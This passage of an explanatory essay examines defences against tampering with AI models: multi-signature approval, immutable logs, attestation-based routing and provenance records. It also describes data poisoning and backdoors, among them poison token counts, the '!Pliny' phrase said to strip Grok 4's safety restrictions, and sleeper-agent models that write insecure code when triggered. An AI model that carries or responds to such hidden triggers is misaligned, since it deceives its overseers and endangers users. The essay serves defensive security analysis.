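which is about 0.12%, or 1 in 845. The other figures follow in the same way:

| Signatures required | Chance in a year that attackers have enough keys | Chance at a given moment that too few approvers are available |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 5.9% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 0.7% |
| Three of three | 0.0008% | 14% |

As with The Update Framework's root keys, the real risk is higher because one cause can affect several key holders. An executive might pressure two approvers at once. Giving an outside auditor one of the three keys would not help unless the company made the auditor's signature compulsory, since the two employees could otherwise leave the auditor out.

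Automation can also make two approvals little safer than one. If Amina and Ben both ask the same AI model to review a change, a trick that fools the model once will probably get both signatures. The program that displays a proposal could also show them a harmless prompt while sending the digest of a different one to be signed, so each approver should compute the digests on their own machine.

A rule that two people must approve every change is hardest to apply in an emergency. If a chatbot starts producing offensive posts overnight, the company can't wait for two people to wake up and read a new prompt. It can let one person on duty switch the model off or return to a previous release that the approvers have marked as safe to restore, but that person should not be able to introduce anything new.

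### Logs and the servers themselves

Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging who approved each deployment, which tests the approver relied on and how they expected the model to behave. An administrator who can edit this log can remove their own name, so a company should immediately send each entry to a machine run by a different team or to storage where entries can't be changed or deleted.

An administrator who can't edit old log entries may still be able to stop new ones from being sent. To prevent this, the server can reject any release that lacks a signed receipt from the log, much as a verifier does with a transparency log.

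All of this depends on the server applying the rule. An administrator could replace the server's loading program with one that ignores signatures. Encrypting the approved weights and giving the decryption key only to machines that pass attestation helps keep the weights secret, but it doesn't prevent someone from replacing them, because an attacker doesn't need that key to load their own weights.

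The developer can instead have the system that distributes users' requests send them only to servers whose attestation reports show an approved loading program, approved weights and an approved prompt. A server with swapped weights could still run, but it would receive no requests. A separate team should administer the distributing system, since anyone who controls it could send requests to an unapproved server.

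### Backdoors trained in before signing

Even if every approver is honest, they may sign a model that already contains a backdoor. They cannot understand billions of weights by reading them, as they can a system prompt of a few pages, so they depend on test results and on the people or programs that ran the tests.

An attacker may not need access to the company to plant one. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. At 1,150 tokens each, the documents contain about 287,500 tokens. Filtering makes the attacker supply more. If a filter catches a share c of the poison, the amount needed is

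287,500 / (1 − c)

With a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, the attacker needs about 290 million tokens of poisoned text. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that a model with 5 trillion weights would train on 100 trillion tokens, so the poison would make up 0.00029% of the training data. The 290 million figure assumes that 250 documents would still be enough to poison a model hundreds of times larger than those Anthropic tested. An outside attacker also cannot be sure that the developer will select the poisoned text for training, or that later training won't remove its effect.

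Something similar seems to have happened by accident with Grok 4. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had published many prompts on X for getting around the safety rules of AI models. xAI trained Grok 4 on posts from X, and according to Banerjee's essay, typing "!Pliny" was then enough to remove the model's safety restrictions. Banerjee calls this unintentional and says there was no evidence that Pliny had secretly poisoned public code. The later IAPS report describes a deliberate case, in which Pliny created a backdoor in another model, DeepSeek R1, by placing text in public code repositories.

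An insider can tamper with training data more precisely than an outsider, because they can study the filters and add examples to the smaller, private datasets that developers use late in training. Anthropic's "sleeper agents" experiment trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared, and then to misbehave, for instance by writing insecure code. These backdoors survived standard safety training.

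The poisoned examples in that experiment contained the trigger in plain text, so someone who inspected the data might have found it. Newer methods leave no such text to find. In one experiment, a model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This works only if both models derive from the same base model, which is often true when a developer trains on text that its own models wrote. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to act like the good Terminator from the second film. When they told it the year was 1984, it took on the goals of the evil Terminator from the first film, although the training data contained no examples of that behaviour.

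Testing a model's answers is also unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the testers would have to come across the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think examining the weights and the model's internal activity is more promising, but warn that attackers can design backdoors to evade these methods too.

Integrity checks on the training data can help a developer find backdoors. Banerjee suggests that a developer with a protected digest of all the training data can run the whole dataset through the finished model and watch for bad behaviour, because a trigger in the data would set off the backdoor. The developer would need a rough idea of what behaviour to look for, and the run would take a lot of computation. The method would probably miss a case like the Terminator one, where the trigger was not in the data.

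A signed history of the model lists the data, code and earlier weights behind each version. If the developer discovers a poisoned file or a compromised model, they can also use this history to find every model that learned from that file or from text the compromised model wrote. The history does not show that any of the data was harmless, so Banerjee and Aarne also recommend treating a deployed model as possibly compromised, by monitoring what it does and limiting what it can reach.

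### Is integrity neglected beside secrecy?

Banerjee and Aarne argue that the AI industry gives integrity too little attention compared with secrecy. Developers have a detailed framework for preventing theft in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They also have strong commercial reasons to keep their services running, since an outage costs them money at once. Banerjee and Aarne find no equivalent framework for preventing tampering, and doubt that market incentives alone will lead companies to fund the work. They want the US government to organise test attacks on AI developers, have NIST write voluntary security standards, set up a centre for sharing threat information, and fund research.

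The argument is right that secrecy and integrity need different controls, since a company could make its weights impossible to copy and still let one engineer replace them. But the controls overlap more than the argument suggests, because many measures against theft, such as limiting server logins, also make tampering harder. The signing format that NVIDIA and others use for published models is also a start, although it doesn't govern who may approve a model inside the company.

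A stronger reply in Banerjee's essay is that the attacks may do less harm than they seem to. Testing before release would quite plausibly reveal a backdoor that activates in many situations, such as whenever a model works on American software. A backdoor that responds only to an obscure phrase is easier to hide, but it affects only the places where that phrase appears. Comparing the weights with saved copies reveals crude changes. If attackers must choose between being caught and achieving little, developers may be right to worry more about theft.

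This reply works well against an attacker who wants to damage software everywhere. It works less well against an attacker with a particular target, who, as Banerjee notes, could plant the phrase in code they have already broken into. It is weakest where the phrase is a password that removes a model's safety restrictions, because only one person needs to know it, testers are very unlikely to guess it, and the harm depends on what the model can do rather than on how often the phrase appears.
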